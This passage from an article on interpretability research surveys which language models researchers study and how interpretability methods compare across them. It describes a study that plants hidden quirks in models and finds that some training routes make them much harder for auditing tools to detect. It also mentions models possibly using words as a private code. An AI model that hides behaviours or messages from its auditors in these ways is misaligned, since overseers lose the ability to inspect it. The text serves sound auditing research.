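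Qwen's frequent releases make it hard for researchers to keep a stable subject. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Qwen-Scope's SAEs cover Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, so researchers who move to Qwen3.8 have to train new ones or test whether the old ones still work.

### Forty-three models on Neuronpedia

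Researchers had ready-made tools for Qwen-Scope soon after its release. SAELens can load the SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B one layer at a time, according to Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*. In May 2026, Neuronpedia showed latents from layer 31 of that model, but visitors could not yet test them on their own text.

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models, counting base and chat versions separately:

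| Developer | Models | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | 21 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 | 12 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B (two versions), Llama 3.3 70B | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small, gpt-oss-20b, CircuitGPT-Python | 3 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B | 2 |
| EleutherAI | Pythia 70M | 1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 |

So researchers had many more models to choose from, but 33 of the 43 came from two companies. The amount of material for each model also varies. Gemma 3 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer, while other models have an SAE for one layer or only a page for each neuron. In November, Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Adding neurons doesn't require training SAEs.

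GPT-2 small was still on the list, along with two very different OpenAI models, CircuitGPT-Python and gpt-oss-20b. CircuitGPT-Python comes from a project in which OpenAI trained transformers with mostly zero weights so that people could read their circuits. This revives the idea behind Nanda's small models of 2022. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and a larger version in August 2025, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2. gpt-oss-20b is an MoE model that reasons before it answers, so researchers can use it to study behaviour that GPT-2 small doesn't have. The researcher Andy Arditi trained BatchTopK SAEs for it.

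### Olmo 3 and open training data

The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models cannot replace Pythia for studying how training shapes a model, because their developers keep the training data private. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its Olmo 3 models with their training data, code and checkpoints saved during training. A researcher who finds a latent for some concept in Olmo 3 can look for the text that taught the model that concept and use the checkpoints to see when the model learned it.

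Olmo 3 goes further than Pythia because Ai2 also published the data for the later stages that turn a base model into a chat model, so researchers can search it for the origin of refusals. But Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, while Pythia comes in eight, so Pythia is still better for studying how a circuit changes with scale. Researchers with little compute may prefer the 1-billion-parameter version of the older Olmo 2.

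### Three methods that need no SAE suite

Neuronpedia also hosts demos of three methods from Anthropic and its fellowship programme that work without SAEs.

The Assistant Axis (January 2026), by Lu and colleagues, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three large chat models from different companies. A chat model normally plays a helpful assistant but can also take on other characters. Lu's team had the models play many roles, then subtracted the average activation across those roles from the average for the normal assistant. This gave a direction in each model's activations. How far an activation points along it shows whether the model is drifting out of character, and limiting that drift during a conversation keeps the model closer to its usual behaviour.

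Natural language autoencoders (May 2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues, replace an SAE's latents with a passage of text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate. The text may still be false in the ordinary sense, since the two models could learn to use certain words as a private code.

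The Jacobian lens (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, is a logit lens modified to work better in early layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of an output changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. In outline, the new lens uses an average Jacobian to convert the residual stream at layer ℓ into the directions of the last layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

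At the last layer there is nothing left to convert, so the result is the same as the logit lens.

#### Is it cheaper to change subject?

The Assistant Axis and the Jacobian lens are easier to apply to a new model than Qwen-Scope's sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Finding the Assistant Axis takes only runs of the model and some averaging. The Jacobian lens needs one *d* × *d* matrix per layer, or 4.2 million numbers for a model of width 2,048. A Qwen-Scope SAE for a model of that width has at least 134 million parameters, 32 times as many.

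Methods that describe activations in words save less work, because someone has to train a language model to read each new subject model's activations and may have to retrain it when the developer updates the subject model.

Applying older methods to new models also takes little computing power. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked why models fail to count letters in words. They used probes, the logit lens and activation patching on 12 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, all on a computer with one 48 GB graphics card. The models got about a third of the answers right, no better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3. But the researchers could often read the right count from the middle layers, and found that a few components near the end of the model, mostly MLPs, lowered its probability.

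This pattern appeared in all three families, though the mistakes differed. Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers evenly. If Datta's team had used only Gemma 2 2B, they might have tried to explain a bias toward "1" that Llama doesn't have.

Even if a method requires fewer resources, researchers still have to check its results on the new model against cases where the correct answer is known.

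### How much had usage spread?

Tools on a website don't show which models researchers study, and there seems to be no published count of interpretability papers by model and year. The NNsight team's survey of 184 papers mainly shows how capable the models were, and because it dates from 2024, it doesn't cover the period after Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope.

Three papers from April to August 2026 show some of the variety, though they are far too few to estimate any model's share. Datta's team used the 12 models above. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used Olmo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge et al., 2026) presented software for combining interpretability tools and demonstrated it on GPT-2 small, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B.

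None of the three papers used a model released in 2026. The first two used several models to study the same question, whereas Makou's team chose each model because of an earlier result or an existing SAE. Counting only one model per paper would hide this difference.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In AI safety, a model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to behave in an odd or undesirable way. Because they know the behaviour in advance, they can test whether an interpretability method finds it. Szablewski and colleagues asked whether the result of such a test depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

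They planted three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the conversation turns to the military. For each quirk they trained models in seven ways. Six of these add the quirk to a finished chat model, using one of three kinds of training data, with or without unrelated text mixed in:

- example conversations that show the quirk;
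- documents, such as news articles, that mention it indirectly;
- pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The seventh is meant to be more realistic. The team repeated the DPO stage of Olmo 2's original training after changing part of the data to fit the quirk. They needed Ai2's published data to do this.

A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all the versions showed the quirk about equally often when it was relevant. Most were within six percentage points of the realistic version. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

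They made 61 models this way. They also trained 96 "students", each of which learned a quirk by imitating a model from the other family, so a Gemma student had an Olmo teacher and vice versa.

One of the four methods they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator model guessed the quirk from the oracle's answers. The table shows how often its guesses were right.

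| Models | Quirk identified |
| --- | --- |
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, realistic DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of models with realistic DPO | 4.8% |

A safety team that tested activation oracles only on the easier kinds of model would trust the oracles far too much. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the added quirks are easy to find partly because the training text is written unnaturally, and that a student model doesn't pick up that unnatural style because it learns from its teacher's ordinary responses.

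Other attempts to make quirks harder to find were less reliable. In eight comparisons on Olmo, mixing in unrelated text clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Changing the source of the submarine data also changed how easily the methods found the quirk. Retraining on the same data in a different order had a much smaller effect, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although the team tested this only on the cake quirk.

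The other methods were logit lens, Jacobian lens and steering, all applied to the difference between a model's activations and those of the original model. This comparison generally improved their results, but someone auditing a new commercial model may have no original model to compare it with. The team also tried SAEs, but got too little signal to include them in the main results.

#### What the choice of base model changed

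The seven training methods ranked similarly on Olmo and Gemma for the Italian food quirk, with both activation oracles and steering. They ranked quite differently for the cake quirk, and results for the submarine quirk were mixed. Szablewski and colleagues therefore warn against assuming, without further tests, that a method tested on one base model works on others.

The evidence for this warning is more limited than the evidence about training methods, because it comes from only two base models, both with about 1 billion parameters. They differ in architecture, data and earlier chat training, any of which could explain the different results. The quirks were also harmless, and models this small may not be capable of something like strategic deception. Still, two models were enough to change the rankings, and most methods have been tested on very few models.

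### For and against a shared subject

The best argument for studying a shared model is that researchers can check each other's work. Makou and colleagues tested their software by repeating part of the IOI study by Wang's team on GPT-2 small. The software identified the same three name mover heads as the strongest, but patching through the S-inhibition heads lowered the score for only two of them and slightly raised it for the third, head 9.6. Makou's team could spot this mismatch because Wang's team had published a detailed account of the same model.

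Sharing a model also saves money, because other groups can use one group's SAEs and labels. People who know a model well are less likely to misread its quirks. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability to produce claims that others can reproduce and disprove. Such claims are easier to test when many groups already have the model loaded.

The case against relying on one model is that researchers can mistake facts about it for facts about language models in general. This has happened, or nearly happened, with the heads that decide between true and false answers in GPT-2 small, the ranking of SAE designs on Pythia 160M, and the heads for changing facts in Gemma 2 2B. In each case, researchers noticed the problem only because someone tried a second model.

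A model that many researchers study also becomes less representative over time, because the models people use increasingly differ from it in kind and are now much larger. According to eWeek, the largest Qwen3.8 model is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would fill sixty 80 GB graphics cards. Few outsiders can study it directly, so they need smaller stand-ins, and they should rely less on any single one as the conclusion becomes more important.

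The two sides are more compatible than they seem, because many methods take little extra work to run on a second model, and the first remains useful as a reference. MIB already takes this approach, with four models. Szablewski and colleagues want benchmarks to vary the training method as well as the base model. To make this easier, they published their models and training data, so another group can test a method on dozens of versions of the same three quirks without training any models.
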